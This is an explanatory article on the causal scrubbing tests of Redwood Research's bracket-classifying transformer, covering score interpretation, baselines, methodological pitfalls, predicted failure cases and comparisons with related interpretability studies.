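The control scores so well partly because the rest of the explanation remains in place. Head 2.1 still receives a string that matches the reference on the elevation test, and heads 1.0 and 2.0 still receive the correct first bracket. If those checks worked perfectly, they would catch every unbalanced string except those that begin with `(`, have too many `)` and never have negative elevation, such as `(())))`. These make up only about 6% of all 40-bracket strings.

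A random string also usually has unequal totals, which pushes the model towards answering "unbalanced". That answer is correct for about 74% of references, so most of the increase in loss should come from balanced strings. This is a prediction, because Redwood's write-up does not report the control's losses for balanced and unbalanced strings separately.

### Replacing head 0.0's output with a formula

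Experiment 2b tests how head 0.0 represents the open proportion. The researchers split the head's output at position 1 into φ(p_1), the value their formula predicts, and a remainder. They take the predicted part from a string with the same result on the combined count test, and the remainder from a random string.

Every string that passes the combined count test has p_1 = 0.5, and φ(0.5) is zero. So when the reference is balanced, the predicted part is zero and head 0.0's replaced output is only another string's remainder. If the remainders carried important information or were large enough to look like a surplus of brackets, the network would reject balanced strings much more often than in experiment 2a.

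When the reference fails the test, a swap can change the sign of the predicted part. `(()(()` gives d/3 and `(())))` gives −d/3, but either may replace the other because both have unequal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The sign change should be harmless if the MLPs turn a surplus of either kind into the same signal.

The loss was 0.53, almost the same as in experiment 2a. This supports the claim that the useful part of head 0.0's output at position 1 lies along a single line. It provides no further evidence that head 0.0 calculates the right proportion for each string, because a mistake in that calculation would already have raised the loss in experiment 2a.

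### Splitting head 2.1's input by position

Experiment 3a goes back to experiment 1b and adds detail about head 2.1 instead. The claim is that the only information the head needs from each bracket position is whether that position passes the elevation test. If so, the input at each position can come from a different string.

The researchers first draw a string that matches the reference on the elevation test as a whole. Then, for each position i in that string, they draw another string that has the same pass-or-fail result at position i and contains at least i brackets. This minimum length prevents odd combinations such as several [END] tokens in one input. The input at [END] must come from a string of the same length that ends in the same kind of bracket.

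For example, if the string drawn for head 2.1 is `())(()`, the input at position 4 must come from a string that fails at position 4. The inputs at the other five positions must come from strings that pass at those positions, though these strings may fail elsewhere.

The loss rose from 0.30 to 0.97, and accuracy fell to 85%. Nearly all of the loss came from balanced strings, which make up about 26% of the data. Their average loss was 3.61, so they contributed about 0.94 to the total. Unbalanced strings had an average loss of only about 0.04. If nearly all the errors were also on balanced strings, the network was rejecting more than half of them.

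Balanced strings do so badly in this test because head 2.1 rejects a string if any position seems to have failed. A balanced reference of 40 brackets needs 40 draws, and a false alarm in any one can make the model reject the string. If each draw had an independent 2% chance of causing a false alarm, about 55% of such references would be rejected. A description that is right 98% of the time at each position could therefore produce errors on the scale seen here.

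In an ordinary run, the same false alarms may not cause a wrong verdict. In `(()(()`, for example, leaked attention can make the third position appear to fail the elevation test even though its suffix passes. The string is unbalanced, so the mistake supports the right verdict. Experiment 3a can move that position's activation into a trial with a balanced reference, where the mistake leads to the wrong verdict.

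Unbalanced references are much less likely to be misclassified after a swap. Most already have at least one position that should trigger head 2.1, so triggering it wrongly at another position only pushes the model further towards the correct answer.

### Allowing for leaked attention

Experiment 3b uses the adjusted open proportion at each position instead of the open proportion, to account for head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets. This changes which strings can be swapped for one another. For example, position 3 of `(()(()` can now count as a failure, in which case its activation can no longer replace that of a passing position in a balanced string.

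The loss fell from 0.97 to 0.68, and the score rose from 77% to 84%. The improvement came from balanced references, as we would expect if the adjustment removes false alarms. The improvement is more than three times the standard error of the difference, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The adjusted test also excludes some strings that fail the plain test but get no clear response from head 2.1, such as strings that end in `(` but have a large surplus of `)`. Redwood's researchers believe this contributed less to the improvement. In experiment 1b, which does not split head 2.1's input by position, the loss was 0.33 with the adjusted test, not significantly different from 0.30 with the plain test.

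They suggest that this is because head 2.1 rarely has to reject a string by itself. It has to do so when the reference passes the combined count test but fails the elevation test, as `())(()` does. If all the strings had 40 brackets, only about 4% of the dataset would be like this. Experiment 3a is different because every balanced reference has up to 40 chances of a false alarm.

The adjusted proportion does not remove all the false alarms. With an accuracy of 88%, the network could still be rejecting up to 46% of balanced strings. The adjusted proportion is still only an approximation of head 0.0's uneven attention. It also says nothing about which components turn the proportion into a pass or fail. (Experiments 3c and 3d tried to add that detail and scored 84% and 81%, but the researchers do not trust those gains over 3a.)

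### Testing both parts together

Experiment 4 combines the account of heads 1.0 and 2.0 from experiment 2b with the account of head 2.1 from experiment 3b. Chan and colleagues write in their main post on causal scrubbing that a single trial can involve up to 51 strings, compared with five in experiment 1a. The maximum consists of four strings for each of heads 1.0 and 2.0, 42 for head 2.1 and one for everything else.

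The loss was 1.22, which gives a score of 72%, and accuracy was 82%. Redwood's researchers point out that the loss is close to the sum of the losses from the two separate experiments (0.53 + 0.68 = 1.21).

That sum counts experiment 1b's loss of 0.30 twice, because experiments 2b and 3b both build on 1b. Relative to 1b, experiment 2b adds 0.23 and experiment 3b adds 0.38. If these increases simply added up, the combined loss would be about 0.91. The actual loss is about 0.3 higher, several times its standard error, so the errors in the two parts seem to make each other worse.

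Converting the network's score into a loss can produce this effect. Suppose a balanced string normally has a logit difference of 6 in favour of "balanced", and errors in each part of the explanation reduce it by 5. Errors in one part leave a difference of 1, so the verdict is still correct and the loss is about 0.3, while errors in both parts leave a difference of −4, so the verdict is wrong and the loss is about 4. In experiments 2b and 3b, the part of the network that the researchers treated less strictly could often keep the verdict correct. In experiment 4, neither part could reliably make up for the other's errors.

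## How much of the network's behaviour is explained

The combined explanation in experiment 4 recovers 72% of the loss, but this figure depends heavily on which loss counts as 0%. Redwood sets 0% at the shuffled loss of 4.30, which is high because shuffled outputs are nearly always confident and often wrong. A predictor that used only the frequency of balanced strings would have a much lower loss.

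### Comparison with a constant answer

About 26% of the test strings are balanced. A predictor that ignores the string and always gives "balanced" a probability of 0.26 has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) ≈ 0.573.

Experiment 4 has a loss of 1.22, more than twice as high. One of the authors raised this objection in a comment under the write-up, calling the constant predictor "a rock" and saying that the original should probably have included the comparison.

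On Redwood's scale, the constant predictor, which gives the same output for every sequence of brackets, would score 1 − 0.573/4.30, or about 87%. Any explanation that scores lower has a higher loss than this predictor.

| Experiment | Loss | Difference from the constant | Difference in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 0.52 | 0.05 better | 1 |
| 1b | 0.30 | 0.27 better | 9 |
| 2a | 0.55 | 0.02 better | under 1 |
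| 2b | 0.53 | 0.04 better | 1 |
| 3a | 0.97 | 0.40 worse | 7 |
| 3b | 0.68 | 0.11 worse | 2 |
| 4 | 1.22 | 0.65 worse | 9 |

Only experiment 1b clearly beats the constant. It covers what the three heads detect but not how they detect it. Experiments 1a, 2a and 2b are too close to the constant to distinguish from it, and every experiment that splits head 2.1's input by position does worse.

The poor results come from the balanced strings. The constant prediction has a loss of −ln 0.26, or 1.35, on balanced strings and −ln 0.74, or 0.30, on unbalanced ones. Experiment 3a does much better on unbalanced strings, with a loss of about 0.04, but much worse on balanced ones, with a loss of 3.61. Experiment 1b does better than the constant prediction on both, with a loss of 0.65 on balanced strings and 0.18 on unbalanced ones.

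The result is more favourable when measured by accuracy. After all the swaps in experiment 4, the network is still right 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" would be right 74% of the time. The network therefore makes nearly a third fewer mistakes. With 2,000 trials, the standard error on its accuracy is just under one percentage point, so the gap is not due to chance.

However, its mistakes are very confident. If its correct answers added nothing to the loss, its wrong answers would have an average loss of 1.22/0.18, or about 6.8, which corresponds to giving the correct answer a probability of about 1 in 900. The constant never gives the correct answer a probability below 0.26.

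### Whether recalibration answers the objection

The author who raised the objection still considered the explanation meaningful, for two reasons. The first is that the network is very confident and the swaps preserve the variation in its outputs, even under an explanation built to exploit the scoring. Because the swaps use activations from real strings, they tend to produce a confident "balanced" or "unbalanced" rather than an uncertain prediction such as 26%. This makes it hard to lower an explanation's loss by making the predictions less confident.

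The second reason is that a simple correction could remove much of the excess confidence. If z is the score that the network gives to "balanced" after the swaps, a researcher could fit a new logit of the form

az + b,

choosing a and b to give the lowest loss. A small a reduces the confidence, and b can offset a bias towards "unbalanced". The author expected the result to do much better than the constant, but reported no such fit.

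The corrected version could not do worse than the constant on the strings used to fit it, because setting a to zero reproduces the constant. The accuracy figure gives a rough idea of how much better it might do. If a researcher kept only the yes-or-no verdicts from experiment 4 and assigned each verdict the probability that it is right, the loss would be at most about 0.47, however the 18% of errors were divided between balanced and unbalanced strings. That is lower than the constant's loss of 0.573, but only by about a fifth if most of the errors were rejections of balanced strings, as in experiment 3a. The sizes of the logits might add more information.

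Tao Lin, who wrote the software for Redwood's causal scrubbing research, replied to the comment. Lin did not object to measures on which a result can score worse than a rock, but thought outsiders had no reason to care about such numbers "without very extensive justification", including adversarial testing.

The constant describes nothing inside the network, so it is not a competing explanation of it. Chan and colleagues chose the shuffled baseline because they wanted to explain why the network makes its guesses. But the bracket write-up also states a narrower goal of explaining how the network gets a low loss on random strings. An explanation with a loss of 1.22 does not meet that goal, even though it identifies information the network uses.

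An explanation can also score highly while explaining very little. Redwood's researchers point out that one possible explanation treats the whole network as a single unit and claims only that its output indicates whether the string is balanced. This claim allows swaps only between outputs for strings with the same label, so it scores 100% while explaining nothing about how the network works. *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* (2023) identifies this as a general weakness: the method cannot detect whether an explanation is specific enough, so a score is informative only when considered with how detailed the explanation is.

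### Two experiments that scored too well

Adding detail to an explanation normally lowers its score or leaves it unchanged, but experiments 3c and 3d added detail to the explanation in experiment 3a and scored higher.

At each position, head 2.1 reads a vector that is the sum of five parts: the starting code and the outputs of attention layer 0, MLP 0, attention layer 1 and MLP 1. Experiment 3a replaces the whole sum at a position with the sum from another string, which must have the same elevation result there as the original string. Experiments 3c and 3d also test the claim that only attention layer 0 and the two MLPs matter, so the starting code and the output of attention layer 1 can come from a random string.

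| Experiment | Strings used at each position | Parts that come from the same string | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3a | 1 | All five | 0.97 | 77% |
| 3d | 2 | Attention 0, MLP 0 and MLP 1; starting code and attention 1 | 0.81 | 81% |
| 3c | 4 | Starting code and attention 1; each of the others has its own string | 0.69 | 84% |

Redwood's researchers concluded that the higher scores were not legitimate. Some positions pass the elevation test but still carry a signal that makes head 2.1 reject the string. In experiment 3a, this signal arrives intact, so head 2.1 rejects balanced strings. When the parts come from different strings, each part may carry only some of the signal, and the other parts can outweigh it. The experiment then no longer reveals that the explanation is still wrong about those positions.

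A simplified example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that 2% of strings carry a false alarm at a given position, that two parts of the vector each hold half of it, and that head 2.1 responds only when both halves are present. If both parts come from the same string, the chance of at least one false alarm across 40 positions is about 55%. If they come from separate strings, both halves coincide at a given position only 0.04% of the time, and the chance across 40 positions falls to 1.6%. The real improvement was much smaller, so a single part may often carry enough of the signal to trigger the head.

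The same effect appears in the formula for the variance of a sum:

Var(A + B) = Var(A) + Var(B) + 2 Cov(A, B).

Drawing A and B from unrelated strings removes the last term. If the two normally rise and fall together, their sum then varies less and is less likely to reach the extreme values that trigger head 2.1. Chan and colleagues list this as a limitation of causal scrubbing and cite the bracket network as a real example. This limitation also weakens the first defence of the 72% score, because swaps do not always preserve the variation in the network's activity.

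The scores rise with the number of separate strings, as this account predicts. The difference between 3a and 3c is more than three times its standard error, although each of the two steps between them is at most about twice its standard error. The researchers also tried a version of 3d in which attention layer 1's output came from one random string for all positions, instead of a new string for each. This made the loss worse, even though that output was still unimportant according to the explanation.

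Experiment 3b corrected the open proportion for leaked attention and reached a loss of 0.68. Experiment 3c broke up the misleading signal and reached 0.69. The first change improved the description of the network and the second hid a fault in it, yet their scores are the same to the nearest percentage point. (Both losses are also higher than the constant's.)

### Letting an adversary choose the draws

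The researchers' remedy is to let an adversary, which could be a person or a search program, choose how to draw the parts. An explanation that allows several parts to come from different strings also allows them all to come from the same suitable string, so the adversary may choose to draw them that way. For experiments 3c and 3d, the adversary would take all five parts at each position from one string with the right elevation result. This is the same as experiment 3a, so both scores would fall back to 77%.

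If an explanation's score were the lowest that an adversary could obtain, adding detail could never raise the score, because the adversary could still choose any swaps that the less detailed explanation allowed.

Chan and colleagues propose a broader version, in which the adversary may add detail to the explanation wherever doing so changes the result most. They want this to catch omissions as well as misleading draws. For example, a network might use a rule of thumb that works only on some inputs, and a second mechanism that suppresses the rule on the others. An explanation that left out the second mechanism could overstate the rule's role and appear complete. An adversary could add the missing mechanism and rerun the test.

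Chan and colleagues think that such a process would probably solve these problems, but the bracket experiments did not use one. The published scores come from random draws, so they are best read as upper limits on what the explanations would score against an adversary. How far the scores would fall is unknown and would depend on how thoroughly the adversary searched.

One of the creators of causal scrubbing later regretted calling it a "test" of explanations. In a comment on *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, they preferred to say that the method derives a strong prediction from an explanation, which researchers can compare with the truth. The method makes every allowed swap to try to find the most demanding prediction, but they were unsure whether it succeeds. Experiments 3c and 3d show that it sometimes doesn't, because drawing more parts separately produced a less demanding prediction.

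### Later doubts about the scores

In a comment on the main causal scrubbing post, Buck Shlegeris, one of its authors, wrote that his biggest regret, after a few months, was having thought he knew how to interpret the scores. His position had become "I don't really know what those numbers mean." A score of about 95% would have inclined him to believe that an explanation was basically correct. The actual scores were low enough that he called the explanations "partially correct", with no settled way to say how useful a partially correct explanation is. (The comment gives rough scores of 20% for a language model and 50% for the bracket network. The published scores are 86% and 72%, and the comment does not account for the difference.)

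Shlegeris thought the explanations might be anywhere from already good enough for work on AI alignment to so incomplete that they were nearly useless for it. To find out, he proposed judging explanations by what researchers can do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the network or telling apart different mechanisms behind the same answer. Researchers could still use causal scrubbing scores to guide their search for explanations, then use these tasks to check whether the search had succeeded.

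In a later review of the main post, Shlegeris was more pessimistic. He still considered the metric the most reasonable one proposed, but described the work's core contribution as negative results about interpretability. Because of those results, the team abandoned interpretability research a few months later. He thought other researchers had been slow to adopt causal scrubbing partly because it makes their explanations look bad, and that the explanations look bad because "they actually are unimpressive". He no longer expected anyone to produce very faithful explanations of anything larger than a toy model.

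A reply to the review listed more encouraging cases. Its author had used a version of the method to test explanations of small networks that do modular arithmetic, and found that the explanations held up well. The bracket network is also a toy, so its 72% does not show that small networks in general are hard to explain. Shlegeris based his review mainly on results from language models and did not single out the bracket network.

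### Known gaps in the explanation

Head 1.1 may pass information about elevation failures to head 2.0 through position 1, but Redwood's explanation omits this route. The researchers could add it to experiment 2a by requiring head 1.1's output at position 1 to come from a string with the same elevation result. If the route matters as much as they suspect, the loss should fall from 0.55 towards experiment 1b's 0.30.

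The researchers also haven't explained how the MLPs produce the pass-or-fail result that head 2.1 reads at each position. In experiments 3c and 3d, they tried to identify the components involved, but the scores are unreliable. They suggest tracing head 2.1's inputs back through the network, as they did for heads 1.0 and 2.0 in experiment 2.

A more precise explanation is not always easier to understand. The researchers could replace the adjusted open proportion with an estimate of head 0.0's attention at every position. This would match the network's imperfect calculation more closely and might help predict its mistakes, but it would turn a simple rule about proportions into a large table of weights.

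The explanation also covers only random strings, not the adversarial ones in the training data. The researchers say that explaining the network's loss on its full training data would be significantly harder, and that its behaviour on difficult strings may need a subtly different explanation. If they repeated the project, they would train the network on random strings alone.

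## Strings the network gets wrong

Redwood's network is nearly perfect on random strings, but Redwood's researchers write that it "struggles" on the adversarial strings in its training data. They give no accuracy figure for these strings and no example of a mistake. Other models had misclassified these strings, so they are not necessarily the hardest for this network.

The researchers left the adversarial strings out of all their swapping tests, "mostly to make our lives easier". They add that it is easier to explain something a model actually does, and this network does not achieve low loss on those strings.

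These errors limit what the tests can show, because the tests compare the network's output after each swap with the correct label, not with its original output. If the network misclassifies a string, a swap that corrects the mistake would improve the score while moving the output away from the network's original answer. This hardly matters on random strings, where the network is nearly always right. A test on adversarial strings would have to measure agreement with the original network instead.

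Redwood's description of the algorithm also gives the correct answer for every string, whether it uses the open proportion or the version adjusted for leaked attention. Any mistakes the network makes must therefore come from details the description simplifies or omits, such as head 0.0's uneven attention and the exact thresholds in the MLPs.

Explanations of other networks have done poorly on difficult inputs. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested three published circuits, parts of a language model previously identified as performing a particular task. They replaced activations outside each circuit with activations from other inputs, then looked for the inputs where this changed the model's output most. Two of the three circuits failed to behave like the full model.

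### A dip of one step

The published description of the bracket network is detailed enough to suggest which strings should be hard. What follows is calculation, not measurement.

Suppose a string has equal counts, but its elevation falls to −1 at a suffix of length L. That suffix contains (L + 1)/2 opening brackets, so its open proportion is

p = (L + 1)/(2L) = 1/2 + 1/(2L).

This approaches 0.5 as the suffix grows.

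The hardest strings for the elevation test should be those that fail it at only one position, because head 2.1 then has only one failure to find. With equal counts, every such string has the form

`A)(B`,

where A and B are balanced strings and either may be empty. The left-to-right counter is at zero after A, drops to −1 at the `)` and returns to zero at the `(`. The suffix that fails starts at that `(`, so L is one more than the length of B. For example, `())(()` consists of `()`, then `)(`, then `()`, and its failing suffix is `(()`.

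There are exactly as many strings of the form `A)(B`, where A and B are each balanced or empty, as there are balanced strings of the same length. Every non-empty balanced string can be written in exactly one way as `(A)B`, and moving its first bracket to just after the bracket that closes it gives `A)(B`. At 40 brackets, each group makes up about 0.6% of all strings. The first-bracket test should catch the `A)(B` strings that begin with `)`, and leaving those out reduces that group to about 0.44%.

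The table shows how strong the signal is for several suffix lengths and how often such strings should occur in training. The last column assumes that Redwood's roughly 68,000 unbalanced random strings all had 40 brackets.

| Length of failing suffix | Open proportion | Signal, 2p − 1 | Share of all 40-bracket strings | Expected number in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 1 in 2,300 | 30 |
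| 9 | 0.556 | 0.111 | 1 in 8,100 | 8 |
| 19 | 0.526 | 0.053 | 1 in 13,500 | 5 |
| 37 | 0.514 | 0.027 | 1 in 2,300 | 30 |

Strings whose only failure is near the middle are the rarest, because fewer strings divide into two balanced blocks of similar size than into a short block and a long one. The network can still learn about failures near the middle from strings that fail in several places, but it can classify those strings correctly without detecting every failure.

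The network's accuracy on random strings limits how many of these it can get wrong. If all the strings had 40 brackets, about 0.33% of the random dataset would fail at one position and begin with `(`. The network misclassifies about 0.01% of the dataset, so even if all its mistakes were on strings of this kind, it would classify about 97% of them correctly. The limit is looser for smaller groups. By the same calculation, the network could misclassify nearly a third of the strings whose failing suffix has 37 brackets.

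The network usually classifies strings with a single small dip correctly. Head 2.0 may be part of the reason, since it also pushes some strings that fail only the elevation test towards "unbalanced".

### The effect of leaked attention

Head 0.0's attention to earlier brackets weakens the signal further. Take a string of 40 brackets with a one-step dip at a suffix of nine. The suffix has five `(` out of nine, and the 31 brackets before it include the other fifteen. If 30% of the attention leaks to those earlier brackets, the adjusted open proportion is

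0.3 × 15/31 + 0.7 × 5/9 ≈ 0.534.

Without the leak it would be 0.556, so the leak reduces the signal from 0.111 to 0.068. The 30% figure is an assumption, though it is well below the upper limit of 31/40 (77.5%) at this position.

A large enough leak could make a dip near the end as hard to detect as one in the middle. With an 80% leak, the signal for a suffix of three brackets would fall from 0.333 to about 0.045, below the 0.053 for a suffix of 19 with no leak. The extra information at [END] might not help, because it concerns only the last bracket, and a string like `())(()` ends in `)`, just as a balanced string does.

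### Why the nesting of the blocks could matter

All these calculations depend only on the number of brackets of each kind. The open proportion at the failing position is 10/19 whether B is nine nested pairs, `(((((((((` followed by `)))))))))`, or nine copies of `()`. If the network accepts one of these strings and rejects the other, neither the open proportion nor the adjusted version can explain the difference.

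Attention that varies by position could explain these errors. In the nested block, all the `(` come before all the `)`, so a head that gives more attention to later brackets overcounts the `)`. In the flat block, each `(` is next to a `)`, so most of the error cancels.

The next table shows how large this effect could be for a failing suffix of 19 brackets if attention changes steadily across the suffix, from 10% below its average at one end to 10% above at the other, and no attention goes to earlier brackets.

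| Attention across the suffix | Signal with nine nested pairs | Signal with nine copies of `()` |
|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.053 | 0.053 |
| Rising towards the end | 0 | 0.042 |
| Falling towards the end | 0.105 | 0.063 |

When attention rises, the nested block hides the dip completely, while the flat block hides only a fifth of it. Longer nested blocks can hide the dip even when attention is less uneven. For a suffix of 37, a rise from about 5% below average to 5% above would be enough.

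Falling attention makes dips easier to detect, but it also causes false alarms. A balanced suffix of nine nested pairs would produce a signal of about 0.053, the same as a real one-step dip in a suffix of 19 under even attention. The training data contained far more balanced strings than strings with a single dip, so training probably penalised falling attention more heavily than rising attention. If so, the network should mostly err on these strings by accepting unbalanced ones. This is conjecture because Redwood's researchers mention "various imperfections" in head 0.0's attention but do not say which way it slopes within the suffix.

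The nesting of A can also matter because of the leak. In the example with a suffix of nine and a 30% leak, suppose A is 15 nested pairs, so the earlier brackets are fifteen `(` followed by sixteen `)`. If each `)` gets 1.6 times as much attention as each `(` because it is closer to the failing position, the signal disappears. If A is instead 15 copies of `()` and the nearer half of the prefix gets the same extra attention, the signal falls only from 0.068 to 0.062. The researchers describe the attention to earlier brackets as mostly flat, so the head's actual difference may be smaller than 1.6 times. A smaller difference could still hide a dip if the attention within the suffix was also uneven.

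A string with a deeply nested block, then `)(`, then a shorter balanced block is a good candidate for one the network wrongly accepts. The formula for p explains why the dip is faint, but the depth of the first block matters only if attention varies by position.

Anyone with the weights could test this by comparing the network's answers on pairs of strings with the same lengths for A and B, one nested and one flat. If only the lengths matter, both strings in a pair should get nearly the same score. arena-in-12-weeks lists adversarial examples for the bracket classifier among its optional exercises. It also links to an interactive tool that runs ARENA's checkpoint, probably the same network, on a chosen string and shows its attention and prediction.

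### One closing bracket too many

The equal-count test also has hard cases, but they fall outside Redwood's random strings. Redwood's researchers give `()())()` as an example of an unbalanced input. Only the equal-count test rejects it, because it has three `(` and four `)` but begins with `(` and has no suffix with negative elevation.

The surplus at position 1 is one bracket in seven, so the signal is −0.143. In a string of 39 brackets with one `)` too many, the signal is only −1/39 (about −0.026), about half the size of the weakest surplus signal in a string of 40.

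Such strings may still be easier for the network than one-step dips. Position 1 has no earlier brackets for attention to leak to, and any string of odd length is unbalanced, so the network could reject odd-length strings by using the position of [END]. The training data included odd-length strings as a special case, so this shortcut would have helped in training. If the network learned it, Redwood's tests would not show it, because the random strings all have even length.

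### A bracket counter that fails on long lists

In 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI found a related weakness in a language model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves fewer connections to trace. The models predict the next token, so they do not judge whether a whole string is balanced. One task they studied was choosing between `]` and `]]` at the end of a list, where `]]` is correct if the list is nested inside another.

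The researchers removed the parts of the model that this task did not need, by fixing each one at its average activation, and traced the rest. One channel in an attention head responds to each `[`. The head attends evenly to all the tokens so far, so it outputs the average of that response. The researchers interpret this average as nesting depth. A later head responds only when the average is high enough, and makes the model choose `]]`. The researchers are "reasonably confident" that this is how the model does the task.

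This kind of average should shrink as the context gets longer. If k of the n tokens so far are `[`, the average is proportional to k/n. A nested list with two `[` among 100 tokens therefore gives the same average as a flat list with one `[` among 50. A fixed threshold cannot separate the two lists, even though they need different endings.

Gao and colleagues tested this on lists of various lengths. As expected from the circuit, the activation fell roughly in proportion to 1/n, and on longer lists the model failed to choose `]]` when it should have. They call this "context dilution". It also occurred in the full model, so removing parts of the model did not cause it. Based on the circuit, extra `[` tokens on earlier lines could also cause the opposite mistake, by raising the average enough that the model chooses `]]` for a flat list.

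Gao and colleagues predicted a failure from their circuit and then observed it. Shlegeris proposed this kind of check for judging explanations. Redwood's researchers report no similar test of the bracket network.

The signal in Redwood's network also shrinks with length, since it is elevation divided by L, but the consequences are milder than in OpenAI's circuit. Head 0.0 gives `(` and `)` opposite signs, so a suffix with equal numbers of each produces zero at any length. The correct threshold therefore stays the same, and the network only has to detect smaller departures from it. OpenAI's circuit, as Gao and colleagues describe it, averages a response to `[` alone, so the correct threshold moves as the context grows. Redwood's network also never receives more than 40 brackets, which limits how far length alone can weaken its signal.

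## Whether other networks learn the same checks

Redwood described a single trained network. If the researchers had trained it again from different starting weights, it might have reached the same accuracy by another method. Li and colleagues studied this kind of variation by training 270 small transformers to classify bracket strings, then working out which rule each one had learned.

### Training data that two rules fit

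Li and colleagues chose training strings for which counting was enough. Half the strings were balanced, and the other half had unequal numbers of `(` and `)`. The researchers left out strings like `())(()`, which have equal numbers of each parenthesis but in the wrong order.

A network can therefore get every training string right by following either the nesting rule, which accepts only balanced strings, or the equal-count rule, which accepts any string with as many `(` as `)`.

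The researchers then tested the networks on the kind of string they had left out of training. These strings are all unbalanced, so a network scores 100% if it follows the nesting rule, which rejects them all, and 0% if it follows the equal-count rule, which accepts them all.

Comparing the total numbers of opening and closing brackets was not enough to classify Redwood's training strings accurately. About 12% of unbalanced 40-bracket strings have equal totals, so if all the strings were that long, Redwood's random training strings would have included about 8,000 of them. A network that only compared totals would have been right on about 91% of the random strings, while Redwood's network reached 99.99%.

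Li and colleagues trained networks with one, two or three layers, two numbers of attention heads, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty that shrinks weights during training. They trained each combination with five sets of random starting weights and three orderings of the data, for a total of 270 networks. Each network trained for five passes over the same 200,000 strings, which had even lengths of up to 40 brackets.

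Unlike Redwood's network, these have a causal mask, so they have to check the string from the left, using the left-to-right counter.

### Three rules

All the networks correctly classified at least 99% of new strings similar to those in training, but their scores on strings of a kind not seen in training ranged from 0% to 100%. Most of this variation was associated with the number of layers.

| Layers | Networks | Scored exactly 0% | Scored 90% or more | Typical behaviour on unseen strings |
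|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 61 | 0 | Equal-count rule, or a check of the first bracket |
| 2 | 90 | 0 | 15 | Closest to the nesting rule |
| 3 | 90 | 5 | 13 | Very mixed |

Only three of the 270 networks rejected every unseen string, so most of those near the nesting rule follow it only approximately.

None of the one-layer networks learned the nesting rule, possibly because they have only one round of attention. Redwood's network uses two rounds for its elevation test, first in head 0.0 and then in head 2.1. A one-layer network can average over the whole string to compare the totals, but it has no second round in which to collect results from every position.

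Eighteen networks followed a third rule on the unseen strings, accepting those that began with `(` and rejecting those that began with `)`. They scored about 55%. The figure is not exactly 50% because the unseen strings exclude balanced ones, all of which begin with `(`. Among strings of length n that have equal totals but are unbalanced, the share that begin with `)` is

1/2 + 1/n,

which is 55% when n is 20.

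These networks can't have relied on the first bracket alone during training. Checking only that bracket would accept every balanced string, but also about half of the strings with unequal totals, so it would have been right only about 75% of the time. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks also had some other method that worked on the training strings.

A simple possibility is that the networks accepted a string only if it had equal numbers of `(` and `)` and began with `(`. This rule classifies every training string correctly. On the unseen strings, it gives the same answers as checking only the first bracket, because the totals there are always equal. It is the same as the combined count test that Redwood attributes to heads 1.0 and 2.0. The published scores can't distinguish this rule from one in which the first bracket overrides the count.

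All eighteen networks that ended training with the first-bracket check had one layer and had trained without weight decay. They made up 60% of the networks with those settings. Every one-layer network that trained with weight decay learned the equal-count rule instead. Most one-layer networks seemed to pass through a first-bracket phase, but it lasted to the end of training only without weight decay. The researchers think the check is a leftover from that phase that weight decay can remove.

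This gives some support to the idea that Redwood's network learned its redundant first-bracket check early and never lost it. The comparison is limited because Redwood's network has three layers. Li and colleagues examined saved copies of their two- and three-layer networks that had scored about 55% at some point in training, and found that these had not learned the first-bracket rule.

Chance also had a large effect. Changing only the starting weights or only the order of the data often moved a network's score on the unseen strings by at least 10 percentage points, and in the most extreme cases by more than 90. The number of heads made no significant difference. The researchers also trained LSTMs, which can keep a running count, and all of them scored above 60%.

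### Heads that track where the counter goes below zero

Li and colleagues then asked whether they could tell from a network's attention on ordinary training strings which rule it would follow on the unseen strings. They looked at the attention from [END] and called any position where the counter is below zero a violation.

A violation-detecting head attends more to violations than to other positions. A sign-matching head does this only if the counter is also below zero at the end of the string, and otherwise attends more to the other positions. A head counted as one of these types if it matched the description on at least 80% of the strings that contained both violations and other positions.

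The table shows which positions each type should favour in three strings.

| String | Counter | Violations | Violation-detecting head favours | Sign-matching head favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `())))(` | 1, 0, −1, −2, −3, −2 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 | 3 to 6 |
| `())(((` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 3 | all except 3 |
| `())(()` | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | 3 | 3 | all except 3 |

The first two strings could appear in training, but the third is of a kind that does not. All unseen strings end with the counter at zero, so a head that follows the sign-matching pattern will always attend more to the positions where nothing is wrong.

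Violation-detecting heads resemble head 2.1 in Redwood's network, which attends to positions that fail the elevation test. Neither type appeared in the first layer of any network. This fits the idea that checking the order of the brackets takes two rounds of attention.

Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with at least one head of either type scored above 50%, meaning they rejected most of the unseen strings with the wrong order. But only 68% of all the networks that scored above 50% had a head that met the definition of either type.

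The researchers also tested these predictions on networks they had not used for fitting. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen network that followed the nesting rule above one that did not. Guessing would give 50%.

| Information used | New networks with familiar settings | New networks with unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the network has either type of head | 85% | 73% |
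| General statistics about attention from [END] and other positions | 88% | 75% |
| Training settings only | 95% | 54% |

When the data included other networks with the same settings, the number of layers, the number of heads and the weight decay predicted a network's rule better than anything inside the network did. Information about the attention heads themselves became useful when the researchers left out every network with a particular combination of depth and weight decay, then tried to predict how those networks would behave.

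### Heads that predict a rule but work against it

A head that usually appears alongside the nesting rule may not help the network follow it. To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the attention weights in every head with equal weights on all the positions it could attend to. The heads still moved information, but could no longer give violations, or any other positions, more weight than the rest.

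The researchers grouped the networks by how their heads had behaved on the unseen strings. Flattening the attention lowered the score in networks with violation-detecting heads, as one would expect if those heads help to reject bad strings, but raised it in networks with sign-matching heads. The sign-matching heads had been making their networks worse at applying the nesting rule, even though networks with such heads were more likely to follow it.

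The researchers saw the same pattern when they altered one head at a time instead of flattening all of them at once, and when they replaced each head's attention with its average over the unseen strings instead of with equal weights.

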